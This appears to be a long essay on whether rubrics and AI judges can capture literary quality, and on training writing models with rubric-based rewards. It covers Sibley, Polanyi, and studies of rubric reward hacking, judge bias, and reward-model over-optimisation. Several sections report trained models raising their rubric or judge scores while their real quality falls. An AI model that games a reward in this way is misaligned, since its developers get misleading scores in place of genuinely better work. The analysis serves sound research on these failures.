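The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes two defenses of rules for judging whether a work is good. Stephen Davies proposed rules for particular types of art. For example, a surprising culprit might improve every detective story, even though it would make most love poems worse. Narrower rules have fewer counterexamples, but Davies gave no reason to think they have none. John Bender proposed that rules describe tendencies, so that works with a certain feature are usually better for it. The entry's objection is that a critic who called a painting "almost certainly good" would sound as if they hadn't seen it. This is a fair point about critics, but it matters less in training, where a score can be useful if it is right much more often than wrong.

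A harder problem for both proposals is how to discover the rules. The obvious method is to look for features that good works share, but this requires already knowing which works are good. Someone therefore has to judge works without rules first, although other people could use the rules afterwards.

Sibley later accepted some general rules about what makes a work good. Grace, balance and comedy count in a work's favour, other things being equal. A rubric for stories can therefore rightly include unity as a criterion, but deciding whether a story is unified still takes taste. Anyone writing a rubric has to choose between criteria about ordinary features, which are easy to check but can't guarantee quality, and criteria in aesthetic terms, which come closer to quality but leave the difficult judgement to whoever applies them.

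One could also object that the rules exist but are too complicated to write down. If a story's qualities depend on its words, two stories with the same words should have the same qualities, at least for readers who take them to be the same kind of work. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued that this condition matters, because Picasso's *Guernica* looks violent as a painting but would look lifeless among works with the same colours and shapes moulded in relief. So something must connect the words to the qualities. Sibley denied that complexity was the problem, because a colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another, and naming every shade separately would not change that.

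A trained reward model is a test case for this reply, because it learns from examples and scores new work without containing a list of conditions that anyone could read. Sibley imagined a person without taste who does something similar, generalising from shrewd observation and often giving the right answer. He said that such a person "has not seen, but guessed", and that a slight change to the object could ruin the calculation. Only experiments can show how often such guesses go wrong.

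### What experts know but can't say

Michael Polanyi's *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (1964) observes that people know more than they can tell, which is easy to confuse with Sibley's point but different from it. We can recognise a face among a million without being able to explain how. A cyclist can keep their balance without knowing how, or with a completely wrong idea of how.

But a rule for balancing does exist. A rider who tilts by an angle α at speed *v* should steer into a curve on the same side, with a radius *r* that follows

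r ∝ v² / α

A cyclist stays balanced by steering in a wider curve at higher speeds and a tighter curve at greater tilts. Polanyi argued that telling a beginner this doesn't help them ride. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), which the blog post *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) quotes, he called the rules of an art maxims, which can guide people who already have some practical knowledge of the art but can't replace that knowledge.

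Chick-sexing is another standard example. The blog post *tacit knowledge* (2020) reports that after four to six weeks of training, a new chick-sexer can sort 200 one-day-old chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy, relying on subtle cues. The skill is hard to put into words, but a chick's sex doesn't depend on the expert's opinion.

These examples show that experts may be unable to state their rules. Sibley's claim is closer to saying that there are no rules, which the examples don't show. If the editor follows rules without being able to state them, someone else might discover them by studying the editor's choices, or a model might learn them from examples. Polanyi thought that apprentices learn this way, and the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his remark that they pick up rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". If Sibley is right, however, even a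 perfect observer couldn't write a complete rubric for grace.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers write a rubric's criteria themselves or have an AI model do it. The AI judge's verdict on each criterion is either a yes or no or a mark. Each criterion has a weight, and a program combines the verdicts into a total:

total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here *s* is the mark for a criterion and *w* is its weight. The total serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

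Suppose a developer writes four criteria for the opening of the story about the dead father's house. A model trained on them might produce this: "Anna unlocked the front door of her late father's house. The hall smelled of dust. A light was on upstairs, and she wondered who had left it on." Both editors find it dull. An AI judge might give these marks out of ten:

| Criterion | Weight | Anna | Kettle | Stairs |
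|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows who is there and where | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Has a detail to see, hear, feel or smell | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Makes the death known | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Leaves a question open | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 1.0 | 10 | 8.8 | 4.1 |

Each of these marks is correct under the rubric. The dull opening meets every criterion, so it scores higher than both of the openings the editors were arguing about.

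The developer could add a limit of twelve words. The model might then write, "Anna entered her dead father's house. It smelled of bleach. Why?" This opening meets all five criteria but is worse. Or the developer could ask for an opening that isn't dull, but then the AI judge would need to recognise dullness, which the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) points out that people who write a rubric choose its criteria before they see the work, and a good story may succeed in a way they didn't anticipate. It concludes that marks for separate parts can't be added back together into a judgement of the whole. This is a good argument that rubrics are incomplete, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

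Experiments outside fiction suggest that written standards can miss a lot. In a medical experiment, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after it was trained with a rubric. Three leading AI models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The paper attributes such reversals to qualities that a rubric leaves out, such as relevance and conciseness. AI judges also make mistakes without a rubric, but such a large reversal by the same judges is a reason to doubt the rubric.

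Adding up the marks causes a separate problem, because a model can make up for failing an important criterion by doing well on several minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changed only how the criteria were combined. It recovered a third of the quality lost in training by giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them, and nearly 40% by having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score. Neither change would help with the opening about Anna, which passes every criterion.

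A model's total rubric score can also rise during training while some dimensions of quality get worse. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found this in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* when they split rubrics into such dimensions. The model favoured dimensions that many criteria covered. One of their remedies was to infer missing dimensions from overall preferences, which contained information that the written rubrics lacked.

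### Nine experts and their stated criteria

If experts could state their standards fully, a model given those statements should predict their verdicts better. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts used six dimensions, such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness, to score business proposals generated from patents. They then filled in a questionnaire about their professional background and how they assigned scores, and explained their scores for some example proposals.

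The researchers tried to make a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, score proposals as each expert did. They used a few of each expert's scored examples with AlphaEdit, a method for changing specific knowledge inside a model without retraining all of it. One version added only the expert's background, a second also included the stated criteria, and a third included the explanations too. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

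With background alone, the model matched the experts' scores 29% of the time on average. Adding an expert's stated criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts, left one unchanged and raised one. The average fell to 26%, and to 24% with the explanations included. Most of the changes were small, but one expert's match fell from 32% to 18%. If the criteria had made no difference and rises and falls were equally likely, at least seven of the eight changes would still be falls about once in 28 tries.

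Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' judgement was partly tacit. But because the experts wrote down their criteria after they had scored the proposals, some may have been rationalising, or their standards may have changed. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. (All the reported percentages are whole eighths, so this check may have involved very few scores.)

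The result may also be due to the method. Researchers have mostly used model editing to correct facts, and the study tried only one editing method on one small model. A larger model that read the criteria instead of being edited might make better use of them, and so might a person. The result is a reason not to assume that an expert's explanation will help. It can't show whether the experts had complete rules but failed to state them, or had no complete rules.

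The results also varied by dimension. Across experts and stages of editing, the model matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a reader can judge technical validity mostly from the text, while judging innovativeness takes outside knowledge and a sense of what matters. That sounds plausible, but the model did nearly as well on market size as on technical validity, and market size also seems to require outside knowledge. The model may also simply have been consistently too harsh or too generous on innovativeness, since random guesses would match 10% of the time even on a ten-point scale.

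### Fitting a rubric to expert prose

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, researchers at Meta looked for criteria that would give high scores to what experts had already written, rather than asking the experts to explain their standards. AI judges that compared two texts without a rubric had usually preferred machine-written paper sections to the experts' own. Rubrics strengthened this preference, and when GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for writing a rubric for each section, the machine-written version scored higher every time.

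To fit better rubrics to academic writing, the team followed these steps:

1. Take a well-written paper, remove one section, such as the introduction, and have a model write a replacement of similar length.
2. Give a model the rest of the paper and a set of instructions, and have it write a rubric of four to six weighted criteria for the missing section.
3. Have an AI judge mark both versions from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Take the weighted average and reduce it if the text is much too long or too short.
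4. Subtract the machine's score from the expert's. A negative gap means that the rubric favours the machine.
5. Show another model the instructions, the gaps, and the judge's brief reasons, with the worst cases first. Have it rewrite the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour.
6. Repeat, and keep the instructions that work best on papers not used for the rewriting.

On those other papers, the average gap rose from −4.2 to +2.76. The experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the machine's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

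The original instructions called for rubrics that named the claims, methods and results a good section must convey. Under these rubrics, the machine scored well by cramming in the whole paper, while the human authors lost marks for details they had left out on purpose. The revised instructions were to reward omission and penalize material that belongs in another section, such as exact results in an introduction. A single violation would cap the mark for a criterion at five.

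These are mostly rules that exclude, the kind Sibley allowed. The cap also makes it harder for minor merits to make up for a serious fault. But even these rules have exceptions, since some excellent introductions give exact results.

If the experts had not written better than the machine, this procedure would have found rules that favour human habits over good writing. Under the rubrics, well-written human papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's versions, but poorly written ones scored only 0.37 points higher, so the rubrics seem to measure more than whether a person wrote the text. However, the selection of papers depended partly on AI taste, because a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, had rated 400 papers and the team used the top 13. For stories, the team instead used novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners.

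The team then used the fitted rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model. On a scale where the human text scores 10, and with GPT-5.6 as the judge, the results were:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

These scores overstate the trained model's quality, because the rubrics used for testing were mostly ones it had trained on. Blind comparisons, which are better evidence, also favored the trained model. The researchers preferred its text to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 for sections of their own papers, and by 19 to 1 for stories. These tests were small, were run by the people who designed the method, and did not compare the model with human authors.

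For papers, the team fitted new rubrics after each round of training to catch the remaining faults. After the first round, the model's score on the first set of rubrics had risen to 11.0, higher than the human authors' score. On the second set, its score had fallen from 10.4 before training to 7.0. Training on both sets fixed this, and the team kept a third set for testing.

The judge's ability still mattered. When the untrained Qwen model applied the fitted rubrics, it scored the machine's text above the prizewinners' stories, while stronger judges using the same kind of rubrics scored the prizewinners' stories higher.

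### What counting can add

The rubrics also missed some things that a simple program can measure. After rubric training, sentences in the model's stories averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the novels and 13 before training. The model also used too many semicolons and too few paragraphs.

The Meta team added a reward for surface form. A program measures twelve features, including sentence length, word variety, punctuation and the share of dialogue. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of its value in the author's own passage. Beyond that, the mark falls steadily to a minimum at four standard deviations. The program multiplies the rubric score by the average of the twelve marks.

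With this addition, the average sentence length fell to 20 words, the rate of semicolons nearly matched the novels', and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The model still used less than a third as many question marks and exclamation marks as the novelists did.

These counts illustrate Sibley's point. Shuffling the words within every sentence of a good novel would make it unreadable but hardly change most of the twelve features. A normal average sentence length doesn't make prose good, but an average of 27 words in a story whose author averages 17 is a reason to look for a problem.

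### How far a partial rubric can be trusted

People who think standards can be written down can point out that the Meta team found useful rules without any expert having to state them, much as Polanyi's apprentices do. Sibley's defenders can reply that the rules came from works already judged to be good, that each new set of rubrics exposed faults the previous set had missed, and that a weak judge applied them badly. Both sides can be right, because a rubric can be a helpful guide to parts of good writing without fully defining it.

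Gaps in a rubric matter more when people use it to train a model than when an editor uses it to check a draft for faults. The editor will still notice if the draft is dull. Training uses only the total score, so it does nothing to discourage a dull opening that scores ten.

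## How well AI judges recognise good work

Many readers can recognise good writing that they couldn't produce themselves, and some researchers hope that AI models can too. If a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes, developers can have it write several drafts and reward it for the ones it judges best, without collecting new human verdicts.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tests the idea on two small models from the Qwen family. Each model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, judged these picks better than ordinary single drafts more than half the time, even with only two drafts to pick from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was greater for the larger model.

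A judge doesn't have to be very good to pass this test. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a judge choosing among drafts and finds that if its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, its choice improves on an average draft by half as much as a perfect judge's would. The Qwen models were also choosing among their own stories, so picking the better ones doesn't show that they can recognise work better than they could write. And because GPT-5.2 decided which stories were better, the result may show only that AI models have similar preferences.

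Models can learn to recognise answers that they can't produce, at least when the standard is clear. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes models that learned to accurately check Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, even though the models couldn't find such routes themselves. But *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that research on this gap compares producing an answer with checking it against a given standard. The two editors have no agreed standard for checking an opening.

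An AI judge can help train a model to write stories only if its verdicts match those of the people whose judgement counts. It must also rank drafts from a single model, which may differ much less than a good story and a bad one. Finally, it must stay accurate as training changes the drafts to score well with it, which accuracy at the start doesn't guarantee.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

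Suppose an AI judge agrees with human judges on 78% of preference pairs. Whether that is good depends on how often the human judges agree with one another. If each of them independently matches the majority on 85% of pairs, two of them agree when both match it or neither does:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

Two people agree on 74.5% of pairs. A perfect predictor of the majority would agree with any one person on only 85% of pairs, because that person departs from the majority on the other 15%. By this standard, the AI judge's 78% agreement with a person is very good. It is higher than the agreement between two people, and to reach it the judge must match the majority on 90% of pairs, since 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78.

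This calculation assumes that all the pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on half the pairs and opinion is evenly split on the rest. Two people then agree on 75% of pairs, almost the same as before. But nobody can do better than a coin toss on the divided half, so the ceiling is also 75%. An agreement rate of about 75% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 75% to 85%.

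The ceiling is higher when a panel supplies the labels. If three of the original judges vote on each pair, their majority matches the wider majority about 94% of the time, so a predictor that always picks the wider majority's choice scores about 94%. Discarding pairs that divide the panel raises the ceiling further.

An AI judge's accuracy should also be compared with the score a program could get without assessing quality, which isn't always 50%. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot test with 250 pairs of items such as posters, logos and book covers. The better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%. Another program could have scored 91.2% by using clues in the file names. Even after the team shuffled the order, all five models scored 100% on the book,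 brand and technology pairs. The human experts had been unanimous on these too, so the pairs were probably too easy to reveal differences between the models.

### Predicting readers' votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. They kept a pair only if the winner led by at least a quarter of its own votes and had been posted later, so it had less time to collect votes. Longer stories won 65% of these pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. That left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training.

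The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73% of the time, while smaller open models managed 56% to 60%. After training on the forum's votes, a model with only 8 billion parameters reached 78%. Training on pairs with unbalanced lengths produced a worse judge, which strongly preferred the longer story.

The highest achievable score on this test is unknown. A vote total combines many readers' opinions, which evens out individual quirks, but a story with 14 votes may have beaten one with 10 by luck, so 78% could be close to the best possible score.

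Fein and colleagues also tested whether the trained judge's rankings matched human preferences on new stories by AI models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge ranked them. Crowd workers, people paid small fees for online tasks, then compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked one and chose the highest-ranked 56.4% of the time. That rate seems low for a comparison between the top and bottom of a long list, but it may reflect how little general readers agree with each other. In the experiment that compared fine-tuned AI text with work by creative-writing students, two general readers agreed on only about 56% of pairs. If these crowd workers were similar, the highest rate any judge could have achieved was somewhere between 56% and 67%, and this judge may have come close to it.

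### Taking away the mistakes

Judges can often pick the better text by spotting a mistake in the worse one. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test designed to prevent this. Twenty AI models wrote pieces in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction, in English and Chinese. An automatic filter removed pieces with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and style. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same piece, the scores were at least a point apart, and the lengths were not too different.

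Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy on pairs of creative writing, hardly better than chance. Such models reach about 95% on RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises factual errors, unsafe answers and ignored instructions. The gap suggests that they had learned to detect errors more than to recognise good writing. But the scores come from different tests, so part of the gap may be due to the change from factual requests to creative ones. Fourteen general language models, used as judges without extra training, averaged 53.9% on the creative writing pairs.

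Disagreement among the annotators can't explain such low scores, because one reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, picked the preferred piece in 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. This model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and *Beyond Correctness* suggests that such reasoning may be necessary. The evidence for that is weak, because two other reward models that reason first scored between 50% and 63%, and on LitBench a trained judge did worse, at 72%, when it reasoned first. Length may have helped RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The preferred English pieces varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, so many pairs can't have been closely matched in length.

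### Votes, edits and AI verdicts

*StoryAlign* tests whether judges can pick the best of four stories written for the same premise, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four other AI models first scored the stories written by AI. If their rankings were similar, people checked the majority view. If not, people ranked the stories themselves. For some premises, the best story was written by a human. Across 1,133 sets of stories, the most accurate existing judge, GPT-4o, picked the best story 66.3% of the time. A judge that the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories did so 75.0% of the time.

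*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained a judge on professional writers' edits. The writers revised AI-written paragraphs to remove faults such as clichés and needless explanation, and scored each paragraph before and after. The judge learned from 1,000 of these revisions to score the edited version higher. An edit contains more information than a preference pair because the two versions differ only where the editor saw a problem. However, editing the sentences of a dull story doesn't make the story less dull.

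The team tested the judge on five sets of pairs and averaged the results.

| Pairs | Edit-trained judge | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Human against AI text | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Long stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| AI paragraphs and expert edits | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Human against human text | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| AI text, with crowd votes | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 40.9% |

The first row raises the judge's average considerably, but it may show only an ability to recognise machine writing. Pangram, an AI-text detector, scored 100% on it without being trained to assess quality. GPT-4o scored 7.5%, while random guessing would have scored about 50%, so GPT-4o distinguished the texts very well but consistently preferred the AI-written ones.

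GPT-4o was therefore the worst judge on this benchmark and the best existing judge on *StoryAlign*. The edit-trained judge did the opposite, scoring only 24.0% on *StoryAlign*, no better than picking at random. It was trained on paragraphs of up to 400 words, so it may be worse at judging whole stories. The labels also measure different things. Reddit votes favour stories that entertain the forum's readers, and Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. Edits favour writing without faults that a professional would correct. *StoryAlign*'s labels began as AI models' judgements, which may favour a judge like GPT-4o. A judge trained on one of these sources learns that source's standard, so developers who want a different standard need different labels.

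Chakrabarty and colleagues also had an AI model write a first draft and 20 edited versions. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit the judge scored highest, without knowing which was which. The highest-scored edit had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the judge on 66% of pairs. Agreement was 55% when the judge's scores were less than half a point apart and 80% when they were more than three points apart. The judge was therefore least reliable on drafts of similar quality, which training often has to compare.

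### What AI judges tend to get wrong

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares how people and an AI judge scored 100 human-written and 100 AI-written short stories out of five, with the authorship hidden. People rated the two groups about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The AI judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. These scores would be useless for training, since a better draft can't score higher if every draft gets full marks.

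Even among the human-written stories, the AI judge's creativity rankings differed considerably from people's, with a correlation of 0.23. For surprise, the rank correlation was only 0.01. The AI judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for richness of detail (elaboration), whereas people's were more closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether AI judges favour story feedback written by models from their own family. It compared how often a judge chose its own family's feedback with how often other judges chose it. The differences were +3.8 percentage points for Gemma, +2.6 for LLaMA and −2.8 for Qwen. These are too small to explain GPT-4o's preference for AI prose.

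Another possible explanation is that the training that makes models write predictable text also makes them prefer it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this by having models from each stage of training compare very short stories written by a different family of models. Later training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing. Any such preference seems to come mostly from pretraining.

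AI judges are also influenced by the order of the options, but fixing that doesn't make them accurate. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) tested an AI judge on 30 pairs of texts and found that it repeated its verdict on creative quality 83% of the time when the researchers swapped the texts. Yet it matched a human reviewer's verdict only 40% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. Agreement was higher on whether the text followed instructions, with a kappa of 0.54. Only one person reviewed each pair, so some of the disagreement may have come from the reviewer.

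An AI judge's preference for AI prose is an error only if the readers whose taste it is meant to predict don't share it. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers who compared human and AI stories found the AI stories more enjoyable in 67% of ratings. A judge with the same preference would be a fair guide to those readers' taste, but a poor guide to the taste of the writing students who disliked prompted AI text.

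AI judges can agree with experts more than ordinary people do. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries by experts, crowd workers and two AI judges. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the AI judges agreed with the experts far more than the crowd workers did. On fluency, both the AI judges and the crowd workers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

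The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that AI judges agree closely with humans when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly when rating individual stories. Averaging over many stories cancels out some of a judge's errors, so a judge may be good enough to choose between two models and still be a poor source of rewards for individual drafts.

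Most of the judges in these fiction tests date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.3% on the benchmark where GPT-4o scored 40.9%, but only 48.1% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, so a more capable model isn't reliably a better judge of writing.

### Do AI judges share one taste?

Combining several AI judges can cancel out their separate errors, but not a preference that they all share. In *Understanding Machine Taste* (October 2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues had AI models compare K-pop songs and music videos by 14 girl groups. Six versions of audio models were given 373 songs, and 28 versions of video models were given 278 videos without sound. Each model compared every pair of songs or videos by the same group, in both orders and five times each, which gave a ranking of each group's songs or videos.

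The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos. These figures aren't directly comparable, because unrelated rankings by only six judges still give a W of about 0.17 on average. Converting W to the average correlation between two judges makes the contrast clearer:

| | Lowest group | Highest group |
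|---|---|---|
| Songs | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Videos | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The video models agreed fairly consistently on which videos were better, but the audio models hardly agreed on the songs. For 13 of the 14 groups, the correlation between the models' combined ranking of the group's songs and their ranking of the same songs' videos was not clearly different from zero.

The study shows that agreement depends on the material, but not fully why. The models that judged the songs were different from those that judged the videos, and many of the video judges were different sizes of the same model, which would tend to agree anyway. Some videos may have had visibly bigger budgets. Without human rankings, high agreement could reflect either an obvious difference in quality or a shared bias.

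*LitReview Arena* (2026) compares AI judges with human experts on literature reviews written by AI. Two AI judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect of quality, including aspects on which they matched the experts poorly. The experts agreed with each other on overall usefulness 86% of the time, so the quality of the reviews wasn't just a matter of opinion. The paper concludes that both AI judges favoured polished prose and gave too little weight to whether the claims had support.

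WritingPreferenceBench shows a similar pattern. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4%. The percentages imply only about 23 pairs, so any one low score could be due to chance. But judges with unrelated tastes would have scored on both sides of 50%. These judges seem to have shared a preference that conflicted with the annotators'.

AI judges agree more often on how two texts differ than on which is better. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of AI judges agreed on the overall winner 76.7% of the time and on 20 narrower qualities, such as depth and organisation, 81.0% of the time. Two judges may agree that one answer is more detailed but disagree about whether the detail improves it.

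### When an experiment can prove the judge wrong

The strongest result for AI judgement comes from research, where people often call the ability to choose good problems and experiments "taste". In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. A person or a model chose the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single processor.

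The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280 for Opus 5.5 and about $9,100 for an expert. The models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

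The test in *TasteVal* differs from choosing a story because a program scores every result, so success comes in degrees but nobody disputes the standard. A researcher with a bad idea also finds out quickly and can try something else, whereas a model that picks the wrong opening for a story gets no such feedback from the story. On the TASTE benchmark, where the standard is other researchers' opinions of a proposal, the best model scored only 60%.

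To test how much the models relied on a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times, and Opus 4.5's also fell by more than half. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without the score. Still, the drops are what one would expect if part of the models' success came from frequent, reliable feedback.

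The test did not include choosing a problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. It also rewarded competent combinations of known methods. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a fundamentally new component, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI models choose research problems. Six models read papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only about 18% as closely as the papers matched one another. The models often found the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same specific approaches.

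A model that fails to predict what other researchers do may still have good taste, since a good idea may be one that nobody else has had. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper. The papers had an advantage, because their authors had already tried the ideas and found them worth publishing. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are less capable than their developers' best models, so the result may not hold for a model like Opus 5.5.

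## Why optimising for a learned score goes wrong

Suppose an AI judge picks the better of two random story openings 75% of the time, which is about how well the best judges predicted Reddit votes. A magazine could use it to roughly rank submissions. Training instead searches a huge range of possible texts for the ones the judge scores highest. A text can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

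### The best of a hundred drafts

A simple calculation shows what this costs. Say that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This judge would pick the better of two random drafts exactly 75% of the time. Now a model writes 100 drafts, and the developers keep the one with the highest score.

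The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 is about 2.5 on average. Scores have a variance of 2, because the variances of quality and error add, so the best score is about 2.5 × √2 = 3.5 on average. Quality and error vary equally, so each makes up half of that score on average. The winning draft therefore has a quality of about 1.8, while a perfect judge would have picked a draft with a quality of about 2.5.

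| Drafts | Best score | Quality of that draft | Quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The judge's errors average 0 across all the drafts, but 1.8 for the highest-scoring draft of 100, because picking the highest score favours drafts that the judge overrates. Averaging the scores of four judges with independent errors would raise the chosen draft's quality from 1.8 to 2.2. If all four judges made the same errors, its quality would stay at 1.8.

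*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that quality accounts for a fraction Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) of a high score. It also points out that, under these assumptions, quality always rises with the score. Ordinary noise therefore makes high scores overstate quality, but it can't explain why training sometimes makes work worse.

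### Rare but large errors

Another judge might score every draft correctly, except that it adds 10 points to any opening with a Latin phrase. Such openings occur in one draft out of 100, regardless of quality. The variance of this judge's errors is 0.99, almost the same as before. It looks excellent on random pairs, picking the better draft 99% of the time.

With 10 drafts to choose from, the drafts this judge picks have an average quality of 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the noisy judge. With 100 drafts, its average falls to 1.1, while the noisy judge's rises to 1.8. At least one of the 100 drafts has a Latin phrase 63% of the time, and this judge then picks a draft with one, even if it is mediocre. So the judge that ranks ordinary pairs better is worse at picking from a large set, and giving it more drafts can lower the quality of its pick.

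With 1,000 drafts there would be about ten Latin openings, and the judge would at least pick the best of those. But its error can't exceed 10 points. If there were always larger but rarer errors, a wider search would keep finding them. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the values get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors have sufficiently heavier tails than quality, the average quality of texts scoring above a threshold falls back to that of an ordinary draft as the threshold rises. If errors are independent of quality and have thin enough tails, average quality can rise without limit.

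Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models. One, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that its errors were not heavy-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but extreme errors are hard to find by sampling, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

### How the true score rises and falls

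Over-optimisation happens when a system's work gets worse while its score keeps rising. Measuring this would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, using 90,000 comparisons in the main experiments, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As the optimisation went on, the true score rose and then fell.

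To measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(π / ρ) over the trained model's own texts, where π and ρ are again a text's probabilities under the trained model and the starting model. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain *R* in true score was

R = d(a − b·d) when picking the best of n drafts

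R = d(a − b·ln d) with reinforcement learning

In both formulas, *a* describes how strongly optimisation improves the work and *b* describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Their values depend on the method and the reward model.

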